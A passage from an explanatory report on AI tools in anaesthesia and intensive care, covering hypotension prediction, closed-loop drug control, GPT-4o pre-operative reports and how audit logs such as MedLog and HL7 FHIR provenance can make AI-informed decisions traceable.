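Smaller trials since then fit the same pattern. *Year in Review 2025*, a review of research in cardiac anaesthesia, describes a pilot trial of 150 patients having lung surgery. Using the index reduced hypotension, but kidney injury occurred in five of 75 patients monitored with the index and three of 71 monitored without it. Edwards Lifesciences sponsored a multicentre trial of the index, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial* page lists as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled.

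If the index does not protect the kidneys, the problem may be the blood pressure target rather than the prediction. *Incidence and risk factors of acute kidney injury after abdominal surgery*, a meta-analysis, cites a trial of 7,006 patients that compared a strategy of keeping mean pressure at 80 mmHg or above with one that accepted 60 mmHg. Kidney injury was about equally common in the two groups (15.1% and 14.4%). In much smaller studies, with 471 patients in total, setting a separate pressure target for each patient reduced kidney injury by about a third. The developers of the index used 65 mmHg for everyone. If the right threshold differs between patients, the anaesthetist can choose it before surgery, when she has time.

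### Does the index add anything to the blood pressure?

Enevoldsen and Vistisen raised a more basic objection to the data the developers used. To teach the software what precedes hypotension, the developers took readings from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before each episode, whatever the pressure was then. For comparison, they took readings from the midpoint of half-hour periods in which pressure stayed above 75 mmHg.

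If a patient's pressure is 70 mmHg at 100 moments and hypotension follows 30 of them (an invented figure), the developers' rules keep those 30. They discard the other 70, because a reading of 70 cannot be the midpoint of half an hour spent above 75. In the remaining data, hypotension always follows a pressure of 70. Software trained on these data should learn that any pressure below 75 predicts hypotension. Because that rule already looks perfect, adding other features of the waveform could only make it worse.

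Enevoldsen and Vistisen found the published accuracy hard to believe. At one threshold, the index appeared to catch more than 60% of hypotensive episodes with practically no false alarms. They used simulated data to show that the selection alone could produce this pattern, but they could not confirm their explanation by inspecting the algorithm because it is proprietary.

Davies, Sessler and colleagues replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (2024). Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards Lifesciences by then, and most of the others had received money from the company. The team pooled data from 2,022 patients in nine earlier studies, with more than four million readings 20 seconds apart. They used both the original "backward" method and a "forward" one, in which they started from each usable reading outside a hypotensive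 episode and checked whether hypotension followed. The forward method is closer to what an anaesthetist experiences.

They reported the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating the moments before hypotension from all others.

| Time ahead | Index, backward | Index, forward | Current mean pressure, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
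| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues concluded that the index predicts hypotension well even by the fairer method. It does, but so does the mean pressure already on the monitor, which scored slightly higher at all three times. Current pressure also accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The reply therefore counters the criticism that the index is inaccurate but largely supports the criticism that it is redundant. In *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) argue that the selection may have forced the software to learn almost entirely from mean pressure.

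This affects supervision as well as purchasing. An anaesthetist who doubts an alert will look at the blood pressure, see that it is rather low, and feel reassured. But if the index mostly restates the pressure, she has checked the same measurement twice. To check the alert independently, she needs other information, such as the amount of blood in the suction bottle, the dose of anaesthetic, or what the surgeon is doing.

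The anaesthetist also needs to know how often alerts are correct. According to Dost and colleagues, hypotension followed about 30% of alerts in recent prospective studies. Some of the other 70% may have been correct too, because an alert looks false afterwards if it prompts treatment that prevents hypotension. To distinguish these from false alarms, researchers would need to know what the anaesthetist did after each alert and when.

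### A time budget for one alert

The warning is useful if the anaesthetist can notice it, check it, choose a treatment, give the treatment and see it work before the pressure falls:

spare time = warning time − (notice + check + decide + give + take effect)

The times below are illustrative. In the first column, the anaesthetist is standing at the monitor with a syringe of ephedrine ready. In the second, she is placing another drip when the alert appears.

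| Step | At the monitor | Busy with another task |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 10 s | 60 s |
| Rule out an artefact | 15 s | 20 s |
| Decide on the cause and treatment | 30 s | 45 s |
| Give the drug | 20 s | 40 s |
| Wait for it to work | 60 s | 60 s |
| **Total** | **135 s** | **225 s** |
| Spare time with a 5-minute warning | 165 s | 75 s |
| Spare time with a 2-minute warning | −15 s | −105 s |

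Five minutes' warning is enough for both anaesthetists, but the software does not guarantee it. Davies and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came at least two minutes ahead, and with only two minutes' warning both anaesthetists are late. Fluid takes longer. If the 250 ml that Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues' protocol specified takes five minutes to run in, even the anaesthetist at the monitor needs about six minutes in total.

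An anaesthetist who is short of time can save it only on checking and deciding, the steps that make up oversight, because she cannot make a drug work faster. At the monitor, with a two-minute warning, she would have to cut these steps from 45 seconds to 30. She would be tempted to treat every alert immediately, since a small dose of ephedrine is usually harmless. This would fit the heavier use of vasopressors in the 2021 and 2025 trials, although neither trial shows how long anyone took to decide.

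Artefacts are a particular reason not to skip the check. A partly blocked catheter or a flush of the arterial line distorts the waveform the software uses to calculate the index. Davies and colleagues excluded the readings that the software classed as unreliable, which were 1.1% of those from arterial lines and 2.1% of those from finger cuffs. Over the median 230 minutes of monitoring, that comes to about two and a half minutes for a line and five for a cuff. A live monitor may filter these readings out too, but the anaesthetist still has to spot any it misses.

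An anaesthetist has more time to check an AI recommendation during an operation if she makes some decisions beforehand. She can decide which blood pressure she will accept for this patient and what she will give first if it falls. In *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy reduces duration*, an exploratory trial at Giessen in Germany, researchers randomly assigned patients to a control group, to treatment that followed set goals, or to the same treatment guided by the predictive index. Combining the index with the goals reduced the duration, frequency and severity of hypotension, so some of the benefit may have come from the goals.

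### Handing the adjustments to a machine

With closed-loop control, the anaesthetist makes nearly all the decisions at the start. Researchers have tested it most often with propofol, the drug that keeps a patient unconscious. *Robotic Anesthesia*, a 2011 overview, explains the method using a system called CLADS, and the basic loop has changed little since.

The sensor is a strip of electrodes on the forehead. A monitor converts the brain's electrical activity into the bispectral index, a number from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake). The usual range for surgery is 40 to 60. The controller compares the reading with a target of 50 and calculates a new infusion rate, which the pump delivers.

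Suppose the reading rises to 62. A crude controller would raise the propofol rate, then raise it again a few seconds later because the reading was still 62. But the monitor averages its signal over time, and propofol takes time to reach the brain, so the reading would not yet reflect the first increase. By the time it did, the patient would have had too much propofol, and her blood pressure might fall. CLADS therefore allows for the measurement delay, the delay before the drug takes full effect, and the time since the infusion began.

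The anaesthetist supervises through limits, alarms and a switch back to manual control. Limits cap the infusion rate, so that a false reading cannot make the pump empty the syringe into the patient. Alarms should sound when the signal deteriorates or the controller reaches a limit. The right response to a lost signal is less obvious. The patient may wake during surgery if the pump stops, but may receive too much of the drug if it continues at a last rate that was set in response to a false reading.

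The international standard for such controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, requires manufacturers to consider in advance faults and disturbances anywhere in the loop, including the patient's own responses. They must also define a fallback mode, the state the device enters when it can no longer control treatment safely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers similar technical issues in guidance issued in 2023, and also asks manufacturers to consider that operators may become complacent or lose track of what the device is doing. The guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates what the agency's reviewers expect. Following either document does not guarantee that an anaesthetist will notice within seconds that the device has switched modes.

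### How closed loops compare with manual control

In most trials, machines have kept patients closer to the target than anaesthetists have. A 2023 trial, *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, tested a system that controlled three drugs at once, one each for unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation. The researchers had built the system and had recently added a safety mechanism. All three effects were adequate for 87% of the time under automatic control and 65% under manual control. In a two-hour operation, that would leave about 16 minutes outside the targets with the machine and 42 without it. Adverse events occurred in 54 patients (90%) in the automatic group and all 60 in the manual group.

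Children can be harder to dose, and the closed loop had a smaller advantage in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a 2024 trial with 120 patients at three centres. The bispectral index stayed between 40 and 60 for 79.9% of the time with the closed loop and 73.6% with manual control. Anaesthesia was too light for a median of 5.3% of the time with the closed loop and 10.1% with manual control. Closed-loop control also did better in earlier adult trials, including *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015), with 180 patients, and a multicentre trial of CLADS with 242 patients, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*.

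These results are consistent, but the trials measured success with the same sensor that steers the pump. If muscle activity in the forehead raises the bispectral index, the controller gives more propofol until the index returns to 50, and the trial records good control of a patient who is too deeply anaesthetised. Dost and colleagues also point out that different anaesthetic drugs change brain activity in different ways, so no single index is equally sensitive to all of them. The anaesthetist can catch such errors only by watching signs the controller does not measure.

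An anaesthetist often recognises hidden bleeding by a fall in blood pressure, which a vasopressor loop can mask. If the loop is holding mean pressure at 70 mmHg, it will compensate for the blood loss with more noradrenaline, and the pressure will still read 70. The dose might climb from 0.05 to 0.20 mcg/kg/min (invented figures) before anything else on the monitor looks wrong. When the infusion reaches its upper limit, the pressure falls quickly, and the anaesthetist has to take over just as the patient becomes unstable. Watching the dose as closely as the pressure, and setting a dose alarm well below the limit, would give her earlier warning.

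Giri, Firdhos and Vida (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, describe the anaesthetist's work as shifting from giving drugs to overseeing the system and intervening. They cite a comparison in which anaesthetists intervened by hand eight times per case with automated propofol and 22 times without it. If a case lasts three hours, that is about one intervention every 22 minutes instead of every eight. This leaves the anaesthetist more attention for the rest of the patient's care, but she has to stay ready for longer between interventions and gets less practice at giving propofol by hand.

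Giri and colleagues cite a closed-loop system for heart surgery that needed manual intervention in one case in five. Relying on someone to take over is acceptable when an anaesthetist is in the room, but it was harder to accept for Sedasys, a machine that the FDA approved to give propofol during routine endoscopies without an anaesthetist's continuous supervision. In a randomised trial, patients sedated by Sedasys had less severe falls in blood oxygen and fewer adverse events (5.8% compared with 8.7%) than patients given conventional sedation. However, the machine could not treat a blocked airway, and the staff supervising it might not have been able to either. Giri and colleagues attribute its withdrawal from the market to several causes, including cost, anaesthetists' resistance, and worries about safety and liability.

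### Review the day before surgery

An anaesthetist has much more time before an operation, so a conventional review of AI output is realistic then. *GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to prepare a report on each patient. At midnight, the hospital's software retrieves the next day's surgical list and sends the patients' records, with names removed, to the model. The anaesthetist reads the report at the pre-operative visit and must verify and sign it before it enters the medical record.

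The team tested the system on the records of 600 patients by comparing its ASA grades with the anaesthetists'. The ASA grade is a standard rating, from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, of how ill a patient is before surgery. Agreement was high when the model had data from Taiwan's national health insurance (a kappa of 0.883, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Without those data it fell to 0.518. Anaesthetists also disagree with each other. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same patient, one in the clinic and one in theatre, matched in only 67% of cases. The 0.883 would be less impressive if any of the anaesthetists had read the model's report before choosing a grade.

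Without insurance data, the model mostly erred by rating patients as too healthy. It put 140 patients in the healthiest grade, while the anaesthetists put 39 there. It evidently treated patients with no recorded illness as healthy, which Lin and colleagues call a "default-to-healthy bias". An anaesthetist at a pre-operative visit can correct this by asking the patient what tablets he takes. Learning that he has heart failure is much less useful after his blood pressure has collapsed.

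Missing data also weakened the model's prediction of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The model had rated as low risk 27 of the 49 patients who went on to have these symptoms. The records often lacked relevant facts, such as whether the patient smoked or got motion sickness, which the anaesthetist could again have learned by asking.

The signature is a safeguard only if the anaesthetist uses the time she has to check the report. Lin and colleagues did not measure how long anaesthetists spent on the reports or how the reports affected their decisions. One signature covers the whole report, including a suggested anaesthetic plan, an estimate of the risk of death, and advice on whether to place an arterial line, none of which the study validated. An anaesthetist who has found the ASA grade right 20 times in a row may sign the plan with too little thought.

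### Tracing hundreds of adjustments

A signed report gives an investigator one document, one reader and one time of approval, but a closed-loop controller sets infusion rates that no person approves. If it recalculates the rate every five seconds, for example, it does so 2,160 times in a three-hour operation, and asking an anaesthetist to explain any single result would be pointless.

The anaesthetist makes far fewer decisions than the machine. She chooses the target and the limits, starts automatic control, perhaps changes the target when the surgeon begins to close, and sometimes takes over. With eight manual interventions, as in the comparison that Giri and colleagues cite, a case might contain about a dozen human decisions. Decision traceability for a control loop means being able to find those decisions and establish what the machine was doing around each one.

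To check the machine's part, an investigator could rerun the controller on the stored sensor readings and see whether it produces the same doses. This works only if the hospital kept the readings, the settings and the exact version of the software. For a controller that adapts to the patient, the investigator would also need a record of its internal state at the time. Such details are easily lost. The supplier of the Taiwanese system ran GPT-4o in the cloud, and Lin and colleagues could not find out afterwards exactly which version had written the reports they were studying.

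The anaesthetist's actions are often harder to reconstruct, even for researchers. In the 917-patient trial, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not collect blood pressure readings during surgery or data on whether anaesthetists followed the protocol. When kidney injury was about equally common in both groups, they could not tell whether the index had failed to prevent hypotension, whether anaesthetists had ignored the index, or whether preventing hypotension makes no difference to the kidneys.

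Davies and colleagues had four million pressure readings but no record of treatment. They therefore assumed that someone had treated the patient whenever a mean pressure below 75 mmHg rose by more than 5 mmHg within 20 seconds, or by more than 8 mmHg within two minutes. A surgeon's incision can raise the pressure just as fast, and a dose of ephedrine that does not work causes no such rise. An anaesthetist who injects ephedrine by hand in an emergency will probably write it down later, from memory.

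Suppose a patient's blood pressure starts to fall at 10:14 while a closed-loop system is controlling the noradrenaline, and the anaesthetist switches to manual control at 10:16. An investigator can get both times from the device log, but can't tell whether she was ruling out an artefact or looking away from the monitor during those two minutes unless she acknowledged an alarm or said something that a colleague remembers.

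## What should a record of an AI-informed decision contain?

The device log in that operating theatre recorded both times the investigator needed, but not what the anaesthetist did between them. A hospital can prevent some gaps like this by deciding in advance what to record, but it can't fill them later because much of the evidence is short-lived. The recommendation disappears from the screen, a newer laboratory result replaces the one the software used, and the supplier may update the model overnight.

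### What hospital audit logs miss

An EHR's audit log is a time-stamped list of what users do in the record, such as opening a chart or placing an order. Hospitals keep it largely to check who has looked at a patient's data, and researchers have also used it to study how clinicians work. If a doctor orders noradrenaline at 03:15, the log might show that she opened the chart at 03:08 and looked at the laboratory results before placing the order.

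*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that EHR audit logs do not capture the use of AI models. They would not show, for example, that at 03:12 software had recommended a different dose from the one given. Many models run on a separate server, so the EHR may register only that someone opened the page where the result appeared, not the result itself. Running the model again a week later may not reproduce that result.

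A hospital can build a log for a single tool, as Wilson and colleagues did when they recorded every visible and silent kidney alert in their trial. This gets harder with more tools, and by May 2025 at least 377 American health systems and providers had piloted or adopted generative AI, using 70 tools from 49 companies. If each supplier keeps its own kind of log, an investigator may have to reconcile several to reconstruct a single night in an ICU.

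### MedLog's nine fields

Noori and colleagues propose a common format called MedLog, which they have tried in four hospital settings, including an ICU in Bern. The idea comes from syslog, the protocol that computer networks use to collect event messages from many devices in one place. Each MedLog record has nine fields and describes one run of one model.

The *header* identifies the event by a unique number and records the server, the time the model ran and the time it retrieved its data. *Model* gives the model's name and version and points to its model card, a document that describes the model's purpose, test performance and known limits. *User* identifies the person or system that started the run, and *target* identifies the patient.

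*Inputs* holds the data the model received, or references that can be used to retrieve it. *Artifacts* holds what the model produced while computing its answer, such as confidence estimates or the weight it gave each variable. This field is optional, and a hospital may fill it only for a sample of runs. *Outputs* holds what the software produced for people to read, such as a risk score or a recommended dose.

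The last two fields are *outcomes* and *feedback*. *Outcomes* can include the treatment the patient received, the result, and a grade for how firmly the evidence links them to the AI output. *Feedback* holds users' ratings and comments.

MedLog's user field must at least identify the computer process that called the model, but it may not name a clinician. If software calculates a risk score automatically every five minutes, the field lists a scheduled job as the "user" and omits the doctor who reads the score at 03:12. Noori and colleagues accept that it is harder to connect a run to one clinician on a hospital ward, where teams share the work, than in an outpatient clinic. MedLog also has no separate field for when the output appeared on a screen and who was looking at it. Decision traceability depends on this information, so an ICU would need to add it, perhaps by linking each record to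 the EHR's audit log.

MedLog allows hospitals with little computing infrastructure to keep a reduced record with only the header, model and outputs. This would be a poor choice for drug dosing, because without the inputs nobody could tell that a recommendation was based on old data.

### How messages build up a record

The software writes a MedLog record in stages. When a run starts, it sends a first message containing the header, model, user, target and inputs. It sends the output in a later message with the same event number, and other systems can add outcomes and feedback hours or days afterwards.

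If the model crashes at 03:12, the log still contains the first message, but no output. An investigator can then distinguish a failed run from one that recommended no change, even though the doctor may have seen the same unchanged screen in both cases. This helps in investigating errors of omission, where the investigator needs to find out why no prompt appeared.

The method does not work when the whole server is down, because then there is no first message either. If the model runs every five minutes, the investigator can still see the gap, but if it runs only on request, a night without entries could mean either that the server failed or that nobody asked for advice.

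A hospital can collect these messages without changing the model by placing software between the model and the systems that call it. Noori and colleagues recommend that logging never delay an alert, so the software sends its messages in the background. An entry may therefore reach the log after the event it describes, so the log needs to record both the time of the event and the time the entry arrived.

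Staff can also use AI outside this software. If a doctor asks a chatbot on her own phone about her patient, MedLog will not record the question.

### HL7's label and provenance record

MedLog is a separate log, so a doctor reading the patient's notes would not normally see it. A second proposal attaches information about AI directly to the health data. The international standards organisation HL7 maintains FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common format for exchanging health data between different suppliers' computer systems. FHIR divides the data into standard units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a prescription.

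HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to mark resources that AI has influenced. Every resource that AI produced or altered must carry the label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), even if AI supplied only one element. Software can also mark the particular element. These marks let another hospital's computer find AI-influenced data without searching a separate log.

The label is deliberately simple. It does not identify the model or indicate how much of the resource came from AI. Nor does it show whether a clinician reviewed the output, so a dose that a doctor considered for five minutes carries the same label as one she accepted with a single click.

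An optional provenance record, which shows what produced a piece of data, from which inputs, and who was involved, can supply these details. Under the guide, it can identify the AI system and its version, link to the model card and the prompt, and list the patient data the AI received. It can also name people, and HL7's full example includes a person who verified the output. Because the record is optional, AI may have been involved even if there is no record.

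The system that produced the data declares any AI use itself, in both the label and the provenance record. HL7's guide does not cover detecting AI use. Self-declaration works best where the software prepares the order (level A2 in Liu and Liu's scheme), because the system can then record that AI was involved. At level A1, the doctor may read a recommendation on one screen and type her own order on another. The guide's broad wording seems to require a label on that order too, but the ordering system may have no way to detect that she saw any advice.

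The guide also does not yet explain how to record a chain of models. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) describes two German outpatient practices, with about ten doctors, that already use the guide. One model turns speech into text, another extracts data from the text, and a doctor approves the result. Without instructions for recording this chain, the developers save the output of each step with its own provenance. They are also building a display that will mark each affected item as "AI assisted" and let doctors click on the mark for details.

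The guide is still a draft. According to HL7's page for the ballot version, no official version exists, and HL7's package registry, *Package Versions* (2025), lists only the ballot files from December 2025. The current text carries a notice that it "is not an authorized publication" and changes regularly. According to Health Samurai, the contributors were still working through ballot comments in August 2026 and aiming for a first edition for trial use.

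The guide has already changed substantially since the ballot version, which let developers choose between the label and the provenance record. HL7 now requires the label every time and has added a way to record how certain the AI's inference was. A hospital that asks a supplier to follow the guide should therefore specify which version it means.

### One recommendation at 03:12

An invented case shows what each format would contain. A man with septic shock is receiving noradrenaline at 0.10 mcg/kg/min, and his mean arterial pressure has fallen to 61 mmHg. The night doctor enters her own plan, a dose of 0.12, and asks the software for advice. At 03:12 it recommends 0.20. One of its inputs is a blood lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, from a sample taken six hours earlier, at 21:12. Lactate often rises when tissues receive too little oxygen.

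The doctor notices how old the result is. The patient's hands are warm and he is passing urine, so she orders 0.14 and a repeat lactate. A nurse changes the pump at 03:18.

| What happened | MedLog field | In FHIR | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:10: doctor plans 0.12 | No field of its own; feedback fits best | A separate note | Doctor |
| 03:12: software runs | Header | Provenance: time | Machine |
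| Software and version | Model | Provenance: AI system | Machine, if the supplier reveals the version |
| Doctor asks for advice | User | Provenance: person involved | Machine, from her login |
| Identity of the patient | Target | Patient named in the proposed order | Machine |
| Pressure 61, current dose 0.10, lactate 4.1 from 21:12 | Inputs | Provenance: data given to the AI | Machine |
| Estimated value of other doses | Artifacts | Certainty of the result, if recorded | Machine |
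| Recommended dose of 0.20 | Outputs | Proposed order with AIAST label | Machine |
| 03:15: doctor orders 0.14 | Outcomes | A new order | Doctor decides, machine records |
| Reason: old lactate, warm hands | Feedback | A separate note | Doctor |
| 03:18: pump changes to 0.14 | Outcomes | Record of the drug given | Machine if the pump is connected, otherwise nurse |
| 03:48: pressure is 68 | Outcomes | A new measurement | Machine |

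Machines can fill in most of the rows, but the doctor has to supply her plan and her reason. Without the plan, an investigator would probably compare her order with the dose already running and conclude that she had moved 40% of the way towards the advice, from 0.10 to 0.14 when the software recommended 0.20. Measured from her planned dose of 0.12, she moved only 25% of the way. Without the reason, nobody could tell whether she had noticed the old lactate or was simply being cautious.

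The lactate result has at least three times. The nurse took the sample at 21:12, the result reached the EHR perhaps 15 minutes later, and the software retrieved it at 03:12. MedLog's header requires the retrieval time, which would make a six-hour-old result look new, so the record also needs the sampling time. Researchers in Bern calculated the age of every laboratory value and found that the model's estimate of risk fell as the last lactate grew older. The screen should show the age too, because the doctor at 03:12 needs it more than a later investigator does.

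A hospital also has to decide when the software should ask for a reason. If it asks only when a doctor rejects its advice, accepting becomes quicker, which gives a tired doctor a reason to accept. Asking every time is fairer but takes more time. If each answer took 15 seconds (an invented figure), 72 recommendations a day in a 12-bed unit would take 18 minutes. A reasonable compromise is to ask whenever the new dose differs greatly from the current one, whether or not the doctor followed the advice.

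The system should name a verifier only after that person has actively confirmed that they checked the output. A supplier could instead have the system automatically enter the name of whoever was logged in, but the provenance record would show a review that may never have happened.

### Clocks and versions

The sequence at 03:12 makes sense only if the clocks agree. The monitor, the pump and the EHR may each keep their own time. Suppose the EHR's clock is three minutes fast and the pump's is four minutes slow. The recommendation then appears in the record at 03:15 and the pump change at 03:14, so the nurse seems to have changed the dose a minute before the software recommended anything. In general,

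recorded interval = true interval + error of the second clock − error of the first,

where a fast clock has a positive error and a slow one a negative error. Here that is 6 + (−4) − 3 = −1 minute.

MedLog requires timestamps but sets no standard for how accurate they must be. An error of a minute would matter little for a ward-round decision, but in an operating theatre it could reverse the recorded order of an alarm and the anaesthetist's response. The usual remedy is to synchronise every device with one time server. A pump that is not on the network can't do this, so someone has to compare its clock with the server at intervals and record the difference, which an investigator can subtract.

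A log that identifies the model only by its version number may not explain what the doctor saw. BEACON, the model in Bern, estimates the risk of circulatory and respiratory failure. Whether a high score triggers an alarm depends on a threshold and on a silent period after each alarm, which grows longer for patients who stay at high risk. The hospital also began to withhold alarms from doctors during the first hour after admission. The same version could therefore give two patients the same score but trigger an alarm for only one of them. The log needs to include these settings and the date of every change to them, as well as the version number. For a language model, it also needs to include the prompt.

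Some of this information is available only from the supplier. When a model runs in the cloud, as GPT-4o did for Lin and colleagues, the hospital's log can record the version only if the provider discloses it. Since January 2025, certified EHR software in the United States has had to show users 31 details about each predictive tool, including who built it and how well it performs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a federal rule finalised in October 2026 ends this requirement. American hospitals may now have to get these details through their contracts.

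### Protecting the record from alteration

After a patient is harmed, several people may have a motive to change the log. MedLog gives some protection because the software sends its messages to a write-only address, where it can add entries but not read or edit them. This does not stop an administrator with direct access to the stored files from changing them.

A common safeguard in computing is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change in the text gives a different code. The log calculates the code for each record from that record and the code before it:

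code(n) = hash(record(n) joined to code(n − 1)).

If someone later changes the recommended dose in record 500 from 0.20 to 0.14, the codes for that record and every later one no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating those codes. To guard against this, the hospital can send the latest code to an outside body at regular intervals, such as every hour. Only changes to records added since the last code was sent could then go unnoticed.

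The same method can detect changes to data that the log refers to but does not contain. The Bern team stored pointers to cells in the hospital's database instead of copying each value, to keep the change to its systems small. If someone corrects a cell, the pointer leads to the corrected value instead of the one the model used. Noori and colleagues recommend deriving each reference from the content itself, so that the two no longer match if the content changes. The hospital still has to keep the original value somewhere, because otherwise an investigator could tell that the value had changed but not what it was.

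Adding to a record later is sometimes justified. The night doctor may not write down her reason until her shift ends at 07:40. The log should store her reason as a new entry, with both the time of the decision and the time of writing. FHIR provenance already records these two times separately. HL7's example *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results* gives 12:00 as the start of the event and 12:05 as the time of the entry. An investigator will rightly give less weight to a reason written four hours later, especially if the patient had deteriorated by then.

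These measures can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was logged, but they cannot correct an entry that was wrong from the start, such as a time taken from a slow pump clock.

### Volume and retention

In the Bern ICU, BEACON recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes and produced 223,840 MedLog records for 212 patients in 114 days. That is about 1,056 records per patient, or 88 hours of monitoring each. At the same rate, a 12-bed unit that was always full would generate 3,456 records a day and about 1.26 million a year. Reading one day's records at ten seconds each would take more than nine and a half hours, so staff can use the log only by searching it or having software flag unusual entries.

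Storage is less of a problem for a model like BEACON, which uses roughly 900 calculated values at each step. At eight bytes per value, 223,840 records would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Other AI needs far more space. Noori and colleagues expect a whole hospital to produce gigabytes to terabytes a day, partly because one request to a language model may set off many model calls, each with its own text.

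One suggestion is that hospitals could keep full details of every run of the model during a pilot and after each update. At other times, they would keep full details of only a sample of runs, or of those that meet some definition of high risk, and long-term summaries of the rest. This is adequate for monitoring a model's average performance but risky for investigating one patient's care. If a hospital keeps one run in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it has deleted the details of the run being investigated.

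If a unit keeps only high-risk runs, its log will lack the cases in which the model wrongly rated the risk as low, which an investigator needs after an error of omission. For a numerical model such as BEACON, the unit can probably store every run in full. For larger systems, it could keep a compact record of every run, and full detail wherever a person saw the output or a treatment changed soon afterwards. The unit should keep the compact record for as long as it keeps the patient's notes, because an investigator will want to read the two together.

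### Privacy and the medical record

A log detailed enough to reconstruct what happened at 03:12 contains sensitive information about the patient and about how the doctor works, including how quickly she decides and how often she rejects advice. Noori and colleagues call for giving such logs the same protection as the EHR, limiting access by role and recording who reads them. They also recommend replacing names with codes. Somebody has to hold the key to those codes, because a fully anonymous log could not be used to link a recommendation to a patient or a doctor.

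Doctors will be less frank in the log if managers use it to rank them. A doctor who expects her superiors to count how often she overrides the AI may write reasons that protect her, or accept advice she doubts. Noori and colleagues want clinicians to be strongly represented on the bodies that govern the log, which would help. A unit could also state in writing who may see an individual doctor's entries and for what purpose.

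Suppliers may resist detailed logging, even where the hospital wants it, because a competitor with enough inputs and outputs could imitate their model. With the same data, an attacker might also be able to work out whether a particular person's data was used to train it.

It is less clear whether the log belongs in the legal medical record, the documents a hospital treats as its official account of a patient's care. Noori and colleagues propose keeping it separate. AI outputs that influence care would stay in the EHR, and MedLog would hold only pointers to them. This is sensible for technical detail, since people reading a patient's notes don't want 1,056 rows of risk calculations. But a court or regulator need not accept that a file is outside the legal record just because the hospital stored it on another server.

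In general, the notes should contain what the next clinician needs to know. A doctor who takes over at 08:00 should be able to see that the software recommended 0.20 and that her colleague chose 0.14 because of an old lactate. The confidence estimates, server number and full list of inputs can stay in the log, linked to the notes. Noori and colleagues also suggest that patients could receive MedLog entries when they download their health data, which would weaken the case for treating the log as purely technical.

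### When an AI agent makes a chain of decisions

The recommendation at 03:12 came from a single run of one model, but an AI agent may carry out a series of steps, such as choosing a test, reading the result and selecting a drug. MedLog can link these steps through a shared run number, though its developers say that researchers have yet to demonstrate this with agents. The order of the steps also does not explain why the agent took them. A language model can describe its reasoning in prose, but the description may leave out the finding that determined its choice.

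*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a different design, an agent called Decision2Care that writes no prose. At each stage, a model receives the patient's data so far and a fixed multiple-choice or yes/no question, and returns a probability for every answer. A separate program then applies simple rules, such as carrying out the most probable action or ordering a test if the probability that it is needed reaches 0.5. The system logs the question, the data, the probabilities and the rule.

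In one case, a patient had abdominal pain after surgery to remove the gallbladder. The agent first gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the gallbladder was gone. The probability of the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lungs, was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and rose to 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see which alternatives the agent considered at each point and which result changed its assessment.

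Drug orders leave a similar record. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to one antibiotic, the agent first chose a combination that included a related drug. Its allergy check flagged that drug, then flagged another in the second combination, and passed the third. The log shows all three choices, whereas an ordinary prescription would show only the last.

The log also lets a reviewer remove one result after the event and ask the same question again. If a system like this had recommended the noradrenaline dose, an investigator could take out the six-hour-old lactate and see whether the recommendation fell from 0.20. She would have to repeat the question several times, because the model does not always give the same answer to identical requests. She would also need access to the same version of the model. The study's main model, Jev, belongs to an outside company, but two models that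 can run on a hospital's own hardware performed about as well.

Bao and colleagues tested the agent Decision2Care on records of 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. It reached the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases, in a median of 2.2 seconds. In one set of runs, it was confident about 269 diagnoses, four of which were wrong. Each error could be traced in the log to a single imaging report, after which the agent's confidence had jumped. Removing the report corrected the diagnosis in three cases. In the fourth, the agent had never ordered a blood test for inflammation of the pancreas. Adding the test result did not correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the agent's confidence enough to send the case to a clinician.

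This is good evidence that a reviewer can find the source of an error afterwards, but weaker evidence that anyone would catch the error in time. All the cases were in the past, the diagnostic cases came from one hospital in Boston, and no clinician used the log to approve or reject an order for a real patient. The agent could see only results that the original doctors had obtained, so a report was available for 72% of the CT scans it requested. Bao and colleagues have also not tested whether the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, so a doctor who reads 0.7 as a 70% chance may be mistaken.

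Because the agent chooses from fixed lists, it cannot invent a test that doesn't exist. It also cannot choose a treatment that its developers left off the list, and the log will not show that a better option was missing. The agent answered an average of 233 questions per diagnostic case, too many for a doctor to review during a shift. In a separate part of the study, intensive care clinicians needed a median of 1.2 minutes to review one of its predictions of death, after spending 3.4 minutes on their own. That much time is feasible for a meeting about a case that went wrong, but hard to fit into a ward round.

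## Can a record show that the AI changed the decision?

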